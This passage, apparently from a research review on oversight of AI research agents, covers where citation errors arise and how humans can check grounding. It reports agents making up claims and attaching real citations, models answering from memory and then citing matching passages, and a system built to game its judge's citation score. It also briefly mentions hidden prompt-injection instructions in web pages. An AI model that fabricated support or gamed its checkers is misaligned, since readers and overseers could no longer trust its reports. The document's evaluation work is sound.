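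For one AI-Q report, a search summary about the US Space Force's new office for operations near the Moon included a claim that the office would share its tracking data with NASA and other partners. The claim appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated it in its notes and cited real news articles for it. The orchestrator then wrote of "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases" and kept the citations. The researcher and the orchestrator both passed the test because each was faithful to what it had received.

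Rewording can also make a made-up claim harder to notice. Another AI-Q researcher invented a procedure for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service, including commands that a reader could have tested, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague statement about "scheduled bounds" and "managed capabilities", which leaves little to test.

| Result for the final reports | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
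|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors traced to the reporter | none | 47.4% | none |
| Errors traced to the researcher | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Errors that were hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

The other 0.4% of AI-Q's errors came from search summaries. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it.

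### Why the orchestrator causes most final errors

AI-Q's researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator but causes far fewer of the errors in the report. This is possible because the orchestrator writes the whole report and uses only some of the researcher's notes.

Suppose the researchers write 1,000 sentences and get 700 wrong. The orchestrator writes a report of 100 sentences, relies on faulty notes for 10 of them, and makes its own mistakes in 30. If 3 sentences have both problems, 37 are wrong. Tracing backward from the report stops at the first mistake, so all 30 are attributed to the orchestrator and only 7 to the researchers. The orchestrator is therefore assigned 81% of the report's errors, although its error rate is less than half the researchers' rate.

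The stopping rule therefore biases the trace towards attributing errors to the last agent. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator drops its citation, the trace records only the dropped citation. Correcting all of the orchestrator's mistakes would remove less than the 84.7% of AI-Q's errors attributed to it, because some of the corrected sentences would still rest on bad notes.

Most of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q were missing or incomplete citations, which are usually less serious than hallucinations. But the orchestrator also produced most of the hallucinations, about 60 (30% of its 200 errors) compared with the researcher's 13 or so (37% of 35). Some of the hallucinated claims may be true. In one case, the cited page discussed points that were missing from everything the orchestrator had received, so the model may have known them from its training.

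### How reliable the tracing is

To test the method, Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two annotators judged each sentence, agreeing with a kappa of 0.71, and a third settled disagreements. The method's verdict matched the final human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could be from about 63% to 86%. The method's supporting passages matched the annotators' choices 75% of the time.

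Tracing an error to a researcher relies on at least two tests, compared with one for the orchestrator. If each test is right 76% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two tests are both right only 58% of the time, so the share of errors attributed to researchers is less certain than the share attributed to the orchestrator.

Nobody compared the verdicts for MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit with human labels, and MS-Agent's figures are hard to reconcile. About 72% of its final sentences failed the citation check. If the trace found where nearly all of these failures began, the orchestrator's 52.6% share would mean that it introduced errors into about 38 of every 100 final sentences, more than double its 16.8% error rate in the first test. The leftover note codes may explain the discrepancy, since Hirsch and colleagues accept them as citations between agents but ignore them in the final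 report.

The study also used only 20 queries and a single judge model, GPT-5 Mini, which MS-Agent also uses as its reporter and researcher. The finding that AI-Q's orchestrator causes most of its errors would probably hold with a better judge, because the gap is so large, but the exact percentages may change.

### Two small fixes

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 queries. One replaced the researcher's notes with raw extracts from the pages the notes cited, since extracts had the lowest error rate in the system. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use uncited information. The figures after ± are standard errors.

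| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Raw extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Extra instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Each change raised recall by about 5 points, which is no larger than the uncertainty. If the runs were independent, the standard error of each difference would be 5 to 6 points. All three versions answered the same queries, so a query-by-query comparison could be more precise, but Hirsch and colleagues don't report one. The original system's recall was 58.7% on the first 20 queries and 64.5% on all 50, so using a different set of queries changed the score by as much as either fix did. The 6.5-point rise in precision from using raw extracts is better supported, though still uncertain.

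The extra instruction changed the kind of mistake the orchestrator made. Uncited output fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation errors must have grown from 22% to 47%. The model seems to have cited sources for more sentences, but not always the right ones.

### Showing the writer more of each source

The first fix gave the orchestrator source text instead of another model's notes. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) tested a related change by varying how much of each source the writing model saw. The agent ran on a laptop with Qwen3 4B, a very small model. For each of 63 recent papers, it wrote a cited brief on the paper's topic, and Chaganti treated the works that paper cited as the ones the brief should cite.

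The share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58% when the model saw the first 1,500 characters of each source instead of the first 400. The share rose from 37% to 58% when Chaganti supplied the expected papers instead of having the agent search for them.

Seeing more text did not help the model find the expected papers. The search found only 43% of them and the model cited over 90% of those, so the briefs cited about 40% of the expected papers at every setting. The search missed the other papers before the model wrote anything, and checking the finished sentences against their citations would not reveal that they were missing.

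Correcting the brief afterwards made it more accurate, but partly by making it cover less. In a separate test with shorter briefs, deleting unsupported claims raised the share of claims that were supported from 44% to 69%, but the share of expected papers cited fell from 39% to 27%.

An entailment model made these judgments, and Chaganti did not compare them with human labels. A second checker gave the same verdict on only 75% of claims, but it also showed support rising when the model was given more text. The extra text came from further into each paper, so the improvement may be due more to reading past the abstract than to the amount of text. Even at the best setting, about 42% of cited claims lacked support. The results may not apply to larger models.

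### Do errors compound with each step?

A simple model of a long process assumes that every step keeps the same fraction r of the content correct. After n steps, the fraction still correct is rⁿ. With r = 0.98 and n = 10, this is about 82%, and each of the ten steps would cause about a tenth of the final errors.

In the traces, citation recall was higher than it would be if errors simply multiplied from stage to stage. For AI-Q, multiplying the shares of correct sentences from its searcher, researcher and orchestrator gives 0.380 × 0.292 × 0.691, or 8%, using the search summaries, and 19% using the extracts. Its actual recall was 59%. The same calculation gives 17% for MS-Agent and 3% for TrajectoryKit, compared with actual recall of 28.5% and 7.1%. Recall can exceed the product because the orchestrator can leave out bad notes, and because some of the mistakes that the local test counts,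 such as an omitted second citation, do no harm to the final sentence.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured how many facts a model loses when it repeatedly restates a brief. The brief contained twelve made-up facts, and at each of six steps the model received only the previous message and had to restate all of it. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts remained after all six steps in each of the five message formats tested. Most of the small loss came in the first step, when the model converted the brief into the required format. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, between 61% and 82% remained. When using JSON, a format that sorts information under fixed headings, the small model lost 20% of the facts in the first step and about 5 percentage points more over the next five.

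These models only had to repeat what they received, whereas research agents have to select and combine it. Zeng also had software replace a person's name with a wrong one after the third step of the small model's chains. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message showed that the name was wrong, so the later steps had no way to correct it. The Space Force claim passed through AI-Q in the same way.

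In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that led to later ones in six research agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They used 100 tasks, most chosen because two other agents had done badly on similar measures. Between 22% and 32% of the agents' claims were unsupported or cited the wrong source. Yet in the five systems whose plans were visible, fewer than 2% of planned actions relied on an earlier hallucination. This figure excludes false claims that an agent only copied into its report. When errors led to others in the Google and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the original errors occurred in the first third of the run.

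### Documents damaged by repeated editing

Errors can also enter when an agent revises its draft. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator replaces the whole draft each time, so a revision can damage sentences that were already correct. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage in documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and computer code. They had a model make an edit and then the reverse edit, for example splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so software could measure the damage without an answer key.

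After 20 edits, the three best of 19 models had lost an average of about a quarter of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1% and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones more often changed it. In a cited report, a changed figure may be harder to notice than a missing one because the sentence and its citation are still there.

The simple model fails here too. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after the first pair of edits. Ten pairs at that rate would leave 56%, but it actually kept 71.5%. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least 10 points in one pair of edits. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had had at least one such failure. An average loss of a few percent per step can therefore come from many steps that do almost no harm and a few that do serious damage.

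GPT-5.4 kept less of longer documents, 91.4% at about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% at about 10,000. Removing unrelated files from its input raised its average from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered the average to 68.3%, although it could then have changed only the relevant lines instead of rewriting the whole file.

The setup for those tools was basic. Microsoft, where all three researchers work, describes the benchmark as a stress test in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work between steps. The result also depends heavily on the type of document. Python code lost less than 1% on average over the same 20 edits.

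## Can an output pass these checks without being properly grounded?

An output can pass a support check even if the model answered from memory and added the citation afterwards, or if its developers tuned it to satisfy the checker. It can also pass if it copies sentences out of context or leaves out the facts that matter most.

### Citations added afterwards

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then cites a document that seems to match. In December 2024 they published a test of it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers.

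The model answered each search question using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone isn't evidence, so a model that cites the altered passage is probably just matching words.

| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
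| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage the first answer had not cited | 57% |
| A passage the first answer had cited for something else | 55% |

The study's best-known result, "up to 57%" of citations, therefore measures how often a planted phrase led the model to cite a relevant passage. It doesn't mean 57% of citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. It also doesn't prove the answers came from memory, because the model may have read the answer in the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

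Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller open-weight model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. For 2.9% to 14.8% of claims, depending on the dataset, the model switched its citation to an altered passage it had not cited before.

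They also ran the test without the planted phrase, a control that the original study lacked. When they altered passages that the first answer had cited for something else, the new answer cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time. But it cited them every time without the phrase, so the phrase had not caused those citations. This may also explain some of the 55% in the earlier study. The 57% figure is more reliable because the first answer had not cited those passages.

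Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the passages or from memory. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original number, it had answered from memory. For example, after they changed the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* to say 1952, Qwen2.5 7B still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages.

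| Model | Answers from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they followed the passages.

These rates depend on how believable the false date is. The table uses dates 18 to 40 years off. With dates only two to five years off, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14B model. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the lower figures are probably closer to how often the models ignore passages they have no reason to doubt. Small mistakes in the test can also distort the rates. The first version left the original dates in the passage titles, where the model could still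 read them, and this more than doubled the measured rate for Qwen2.5 7B.

Abbas and colleagues also used an entailment model to try to identify which answers came from memory, but it did no better than chance. This mostly shows that small entailment models overlook changed dates. The edited passages contradicted the remembered dates, and none of Qwen2.5 7B's 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the date it gave, so a good checker should have rejected them. Abbas and colleagues argue instead that support checks can't work here because the model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is right for ordinary use, where the passage and the answer agree, but not for this test.

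None of these studies tested a current frontier model. Command R+, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024. The date-swapping test needs only the model's answers, so researchers could also run it on closed models.

### Removing sentences to find what the model used

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure reliance by deleting parts of the context, the text the model received. The method has four steps:

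1. Split the context into d sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them and compute the probability that the model would write the same statement from what remains. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i is still there and 0 if it isn't, and let f(v) be the probability.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times with different selections.
4. Fit a linear model to the results:

log(f(v)/(1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

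Each weight wᵢ is the score for sentence i, and a high weight means that deleting the sentence makes the statement much less likely. The left side can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero because usually only a few sentences matter. This keeps the number of deletions low, and in one example 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

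Suppose a model wrote "Leaks fell by a quarter in 2025" from the three-sentence leak source. The first sentence gives the numbers of leaks, the second mentions worn valves and the third says when the plant will replace them. With invented weights of 3, 0.5 and 0, and b = −2, the linear model predicts these probabilities:

| Sentences kept | Sum of weights | Predicted probability | Actual probability |
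|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.0 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the weights in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the statement's log-probability after deleting the k highest-scoring sentences. Here the top-1 drop is log 0.80 − log 0.20, or about 1.39. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the sums of weights and the actual probabilities. It is 1 here because both columns are in the same order.

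*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports these scores for ContextCite on two sets of search questions, MS MARCO and Natural Questions (NQ).

| Model | MS MARCO: top-1 drop | MS MARCO: top-5 drop | MS MARCO: datamodeling score | NQ: top-1 drop | NQ: top-5 drop | NQ: datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5 | 103.0 | 0.83 | 34.1 | 54.0 | 0.89 |
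| Qwen 3 8B | 64.4 | 130.2 | 0.84 | 92.1 | 144.5 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18.3 | 40.1 | 0.77 | 34.2 | 51.5 | 0.91 |

Longer answers can have larger drops, so the drops are more useful for comparing methods on the same answers than for comparing models. ContextCite's high datamodeling scores only measure how well it predicts the effects of deletions, which it was fitted to do.

ContextCite did much worse at identifying answers that came from the model's memory. When Abbas and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5 7B, it did no better than chance. One reason is that a model may know a fact and still follow the passage. Deleting the passage shows only whether the model needed it, so testing whether the model followed it requires changing the passage. Qwen2.5 7B could give the original date without any passages for 220 of the answers, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of those.

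### When support is enough

Support is usually enough for a reader deciding whether to believe a claim. A reliable page that gives the film's release date confirms the date no matter how the model found it. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) found in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* that people checked answers faster and more accurately when they could see supporting sentences. A separate model had picked out these sentences after the answer was written, so they were not a record of what the answering model had used.

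A model that starts from its own answer may cite the one page that supports it and ignore three that contradict it. Checking only the cited page won't reveal this, so the checker also needs to look for contradictions in the other pages the system retrieved.

An overseer can't reliably predict what a system will do when its documents change without evidence that it relies on them. Suppose a hospital updates its dosing guidelines. A model that had been answering from memory could have passed every support check before the update, but it may keep giving the old dose afterward. The hospital could test for this beforehand by changing a dose in a copy of the guidelines and asking the model again using that copy.

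What a model relied on also matters when someone may have tampered with the sources. A web page can contain hidden instructions that change a model's answer, and the overseer then needs to find the text that caused the change. In tests of such attacks, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time, although some test sets had only about 20 examples.

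### Outputs tuned to the judge

Developers can use a checker to remove unsupported sentences before anyone sees the output. This can improve the output, but the same checker can no longer measure how good the output is.

Suppose a report has 100 sentences and its sources support 80 of them. The checker accepts 76 of the supported sentences and 8 of the unsupported ones, so it scores the report at 84%. The developers delete the 16 sentences it rejected. The checker now scores the report at 100%, but the sources support only 76 of the remaining 84 sentences, or about 90%. The score has risen by 16 points, while the share of supported sentences has risen by about 10. The checker can't find the 8 remaining errors because it has already accepted them.

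In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately built the judge's own prompt into their report-writing system, Crucible, which ran it on each sentence and deleted those whose citations failed. In the 2025 RAGTIME track at TREC, this filter raised the automatic citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99. All versions that used it scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the separate RAG track, human assessors gave the team's methods precision scores from 0.59 to 0.80.

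The two tracks used different questions and documents, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't measure how much the filter inflated the score. The figures suggest that a judge's scores can become too similar to show which method is better, even when people still see large differences. ALCE provides a cleaner comparison, because people and software scored the same answers. Picking the best of four answers by automatic citation recall raised the automatic score almost twice as much as the human one.

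The filter may still be worth using, since one of the researchers compared two Crucible reports and thought the filtered one had more faithful citations. The best safeguard is to score the final output with a judge that played no part in producing it, and to have people check a sample of the sentences that passed. Dietz and colleagues also recommend running evaluations on platforms that hide the judge's prompts from developers. A system can also become tuned to the judge by accident, for example if developers train it with a similar model.

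### Rewarding citations during training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs, software scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write outputs that score well. Any mistake in the scoring can therefore become part of the model's behaviour.

Developers train many search agents by rewarding correct answers but not accurate citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents built from Qwen2.5 7B, including R-Search, which was also rewarded for steps in its search. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and R-Search did slightly worse, with a significant difference of 3 percentage points on one of the four datasets. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, but could easily have missed one of a couple of points. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so the agents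 may behave differently in normal use.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, rewarded citations directly when training an 8-billion-parameter research agent. The reward was

R = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation quality + 0.1 × use of search

The table shows the agent's automatic citation scores on a benchmark of scientific questions.

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
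|---|---|---|
| Original model with search | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After learning from 200 example reports | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| After 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| After 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating examples written by GPT-5.1, before the agent received any reward. Reinforcement learning then added about 8 points of precision and 11 of recall. The paper's main comparisons vary the content criteria but not the citation reward, so they don't show how much of this later gain came from rewarding citations. The training tasks used a fixed collection of documents, while the benchmark used live web search, so the improvement on the benchmark suggests the agent learned something general about citing. But without human scores, we can't tell how much of the gain a reader would notice.

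An agent can also improve its citation score by leaving out claims that are hard to support. The content reward is meant to prevent this by checking about seven criteria for each task, but the agent loses no reward by omitting a fact that none of them covers.

The content score can also miss errors. Zhu and colleagues had a model change three to five facts in each of 750 reports, then scored both versions. In 46 cases (6%), the altered report did not score lower than the original. The number rose to 99 (13%) when a model wrote the scoring criteria from the question and search results, without the researchers' more structured collection of evidence.

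Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising an agent during training whenever its citation follows a planted phrase. They have not tried this. Since their planted phrases always come at the end of a passage, an agent might learn to ignore the ends of passages. Trainers could vary where the phrases go, and evaluators could use a different kind of test, such as swapping dates.

### Copied sentences that mislead

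A copied sentence passes almost any support check, but it can still mislead without the sentences around it. Suppose a source says, "Inspectors first suspected the pumps. Worn valves turned out to be the cause. The plant will replace them in 2027." An extract that omits the second sentence still quotes the other two exactly, but the reader will think the plant is replacing the pumps.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2023), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 summaries made from copied text for problems of this kind. They found at least one in 30% of the summaries. The problems included pronouns that pointed to the wrong thing and sentences that had lost a necessary contrast or explanation. Existing automatic measures of faithfulness agreed poorly with the human labels.

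The best way to catch this is to interpret each sentence before looking at the source, as AIS annotators do. In the extract above, "them" means the pumps, so the claim to check is "The plant will replace the pumps in 2027", which the source doesn't support. A checker that instead finds the matching sentence in the source and interprets "them" from there will pass the extract.

Copying also passes on the source's mistakes. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967 because the edited passages gave that date, so the false claim was fully supported. The 14B model's answers included a warning more often. In about a quarter of cases, it gave the date from the passages but added the date from its training and wrote that the source seemed wrong.

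A strict support check would mark such a warning as unsupported, since no passage contains it. Training a model only to maximise support could therefore discourage it from pointing out errors in its sources. To avoid this, evaluators could ask the model to label such comments as its own, then check those comments separately.

### Supported reports that leave things out

A report can also mislead through what it omits. The leak source fully supports the statement "Leaks fell by a quarter in 2025", but a safety inspector would also want to know that the worn valves will stay in place until 2027. Citation recall doesn't detect such omissions, because it only covers statements in the report.

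Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure what is missing. Their software searches for documents on the question, has a language model extract a list of facts, and checks which of them the output covers. The model also rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience (s), meaning how central the fact is to the topic. These ratings give the fact's importance:

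importance = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4

The numbers α and β set how much each rating counts. Importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the facts covered, divided by the total importance of all the facts. The table gives invented ratings for the leak example, with α = β = 1 and an extra fact about the plant's manager.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks fell from 12 to 9. | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
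| Worn valves caused three of the leaks. | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| The plant will replace the valves in 2027. | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| The manager joined in 2019. | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

A report that covers the first and last facts has an ordinary recall of 50% but a weighted recall of 41% (2.25/5.5). Replacing the fact about the manager with the one about 2027 raises weighted recall to 68% and leaves ordinary recall at 50%.

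Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table shows the range of the models' scores, with every fact counting equally.

| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| LongFact, questions on 38 topics | 29–39% | 30–44% |
| LongForm, varied writing requests | 20–33% | 4–9% |

Models had much higher precision than recall on LongForm and somewhat higher precision than recall on biographies, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The paper's conclusion that models do much better on precision than on recall is therefore too general. The models covered the most important fact more reliably than the full list of facts.

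Both scores depend heavily on what the search found. A true claim counts against precision if the retrieved documents don't mention it, which probably explains part of the very low scores for biographies. The models also wrote from memory, not from supplied documents, so the results are only indirect evidence about omissions in source-based reports.

Writing more is an inefficient way to avoid omissions. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 8 claims for each fact on the list and GPT-4o mini made about 5. Gemini's recall was only 2 points higher, at 44%, and its precision was 10 points lower, at 29%.

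The most direct way to find omissions is to list, before reading the report, the facts a good report should contain. But developers can also tune a system to this list. When Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible the list that human assessors had written for an earlier TREC task, its coverage score rose by 44% to 59%. Once they also filtered its sentences with the judge's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure, including citation support. Keeping the list secret helps, but Crucible guessed some of the assessors' questions without seeing them.

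## How much checking can an overseer afford, and where should it go?

Checking whether sources support a model's output takes people a long time. In the pilot run by Rashkin and colleagues, annotators spent 11.5 minutes on each news summary. With practice, and without having to justify their ratings in writing, they took 4.4 minutes per summary and 1.2 minutes per conversational answer. Medical summaries took annotators 10 to 20 minutes each in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), and the specialists in *ExpertQA* (2023) averaged 13.8 minutes per question and answer. *HAGRID* (2023), which introduced a dataset of cited answers, found that judging whether an answer was supported by its sources took three to five times as long as judging whether it was informative, and the project could not afford to have people judge every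 answer.

Most of these items contain several claims, so checking one claim may take less time. But claims in research reports can be much harder to check, and according to *DeepFact*, a single one can take hours. The calculations below assume 4 to 10 minutes per claim.

### How many claims to sample

If a share p of a system's claims is unsupported, the chance that n randomly chosen claims include no unsupported ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. An overseer who checks n random claims and finds them all supported can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

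| Error rate to rule out | Claims to check without finding an error | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 60 | 4–10 hours |
| 1% or more | 300 | 20–50 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 200–500 hours |

If the overseer finds one error in 300 claims, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the overseer would need to check about 475 claims in total and find no other errors.

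The calculation also assumes that people notice every error they read. *DeepFact* tested this by hiding claims with known answers among those it gave to specialists. Most of the hidden claims were real sentences altered to contain a mistake. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. If checkers catch 60% of errors, finding none in 300 claims gives an upper limit on the error rate of 3/(300 × 0.6), or 1.7%, instead of 1%. An overseer can plant errors in the same way to estimate how many the checkers miss.

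The sample should also cover many reports. Errors in one report often have the same cause, so an overseer learns much less about the system from 300 claims in three reports than from one claim in each of 300 reports.

### Rare but serious errors

If one claim in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a random sample of 300 claims has only a 26% chance of including such a claim. A simple error rate also gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong middle name.

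In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Only 25% directly answered the question, while 65% gave supplementary information and 9% were irrelevant. An overseer who sampled claims at random would therefore spend about three-quarters of the time on claims that don't directly answer the question.

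About 22% of claims were wrong in both the direct answers and the supplementary information, counting only claims that the evidence could settle. But all six language models tested as checkers were less accurate on the direct answers. Human checking is therefore especially useful for direct-answer claims, and each response contained only about three of them. Having three annotators check one claim cost about $7.50, so checking 300 claims would cost about $2,250.

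*DeepFact* also chose claims for specialists to check by importance and risk, taking 40 from each report. A sample chosen this way can't be used directly to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose a set of medical reports contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them about doses. An overseer checks all 100 dose claims and finds 5 errors, then checks a random 90 of the other 900 and finds 2. Each of those 90 claims represents ten, so the estimate for the whole set is 5 + 20 = 25 errors, or 2.5%. Dividing the 7 errors found by the 190 claims checked would give 3.7%.

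### Checks that need no model

Some checks take so little compute that an overseer can run them on every claim. Software can search the source for each quotation, and it can compare each cited web address with a log of the pages the agent opened. If an address isn't in the log, the agent didn't read that page during the run, and the model may have invented the citation or recalled it from training.

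Software can also search the cited page for each number and name in a sentence. A missing number justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an error, since "a quarter" doesn't appear in the leak source either. For all these checks, the system should save each page as the agent saw it, because web pages change.

An overseer can't rely on readers to do the checking. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people spent more time on an answer when it came with references, but found no evidence that they noticed invalid ones.

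Checking addresses will catch few of leading agents' errors, though, since Onweller and colleagues found that almost all of their links worked. The made-up claim about the US Space Force would pass this check, because the agent cited real articles it had retrieved.

Exact matching can also keep an LLM judge from inventing evidence. In agent tests by Hirsch and colleagues, if software couldn't find a passage the judge had quoted, the judge had to try again, and the researchers excluded cases that kept failing. An overseer should count the excluded cases and check a sample, since they may include the hardest claims.

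### Passing doubtful claims to stronger checkers

Another way to save time is to run a small checker on every claim, pass the doubtful ones to a larger model, and have people read only those that remain doubtful. This invented example starts with 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported.

| Stage | Claims received | Unsupported claims received | Claims cleared | Unsupported claims cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
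| Small checker | 1,000 | 50 | 700 | 5 |
| Large model | 300 | 45 | 200 | 5 |
| People | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

After the two automatic stages, people read 100 claims instead of 1,000, which takes 7 to 17 hours instead of 67 to 167. More than half of those 100 are false alarms, because few of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. The software has also wrongly cleared 10 unsupported claims, which nobody will see unless some human time goes to cleared claims, as it should. A random sample of 300 of the 900 cleared claims would include about three of those 10.

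A stronger model can't correct an error that the small checker never passes on. Using two different small checkers and passing on any claim that either one flags would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

The small checker should give a score instead of a yes or no, so that the system can identify doubtful claims. Chen and colleagues found that asking language models for numerical scores worked better than asking for yes-or-no answers, and that averaging several replies helped further. Larger models weren't consistently better.

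How much less computation a small entailment model needs than a larger model depends on how many replies the larger model generates. Chen and colleagues estimate that a small entailment model can process 2,000 tokens with about one-thirtieth of the computation gpt-oss-20b needs for a single reply. Averaging five replies would raise the ratio to about 150 to 1. Methods such as VeriTrail, which costs around a dollar or more per claim with GPT-4o, make more sense for flagged claims than for every claim. Local tests of each agent can also show whose output needs the most attention.

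### Correcting the automatic estimate

A checker can judge thousands of claims, but its estimate of the error rate may be biased. Accurate human labels on a random sample avoid this bias, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) × [(Ŷ₁ − Y₁) + (Ŷ₂ − Y₂) + … + (Ŷₘ − Yₘ)]

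Here θ̂ is the estimated share of unsupported claims and p̂ is the share that the checker flags among n claims without human labels. People and the checker both judge another m claims. For each of these, Ŷ is 1 if the checker flags the claim and Y is 1 if a person finds it unsupported.

Suppose the checker flags 14% of 10,000 claims. In a separate sample of 300 claims, it flags 42, while people find 15 unsupported. The checker's count is 27 too high, or 9% of the sample, so the corrected estimate of the share of unsupported claims is 14% − 9% = 5%.

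The adjusted-counts method described earlier needs separate estimates of the checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate. PPI needs only the average difference between the checker's labels and the human ones. But the human-labelled claims must be a random sample of the same kind of output, since labels on output from last year's model may not correct the results for this year's model.

PPI doesn't always improve on the human labels alone. The variance of its estimate is

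p(1 − p)/n + [e − (θ − p)²]/m

where θ is the true share of unsupported claims, p is the share the checker flags on average, and e is the share of claims on which the checker and people disagree. With n = 10,000 the first term is tiny, so the precision depends mostly on how often they disagree.

The table shows the 95% margin of error for 300 human labels when 5% of claims are unsupported. Both checkers catch 90% of the unsupported claims.

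| Method | Checker with 10% false alarms | Checker with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 points | ±2.5 points |
| PPI | ±3.5 points | ±1.4 points |
| PPI with a tuned weight | ±2.1 points | ±1.3 points |

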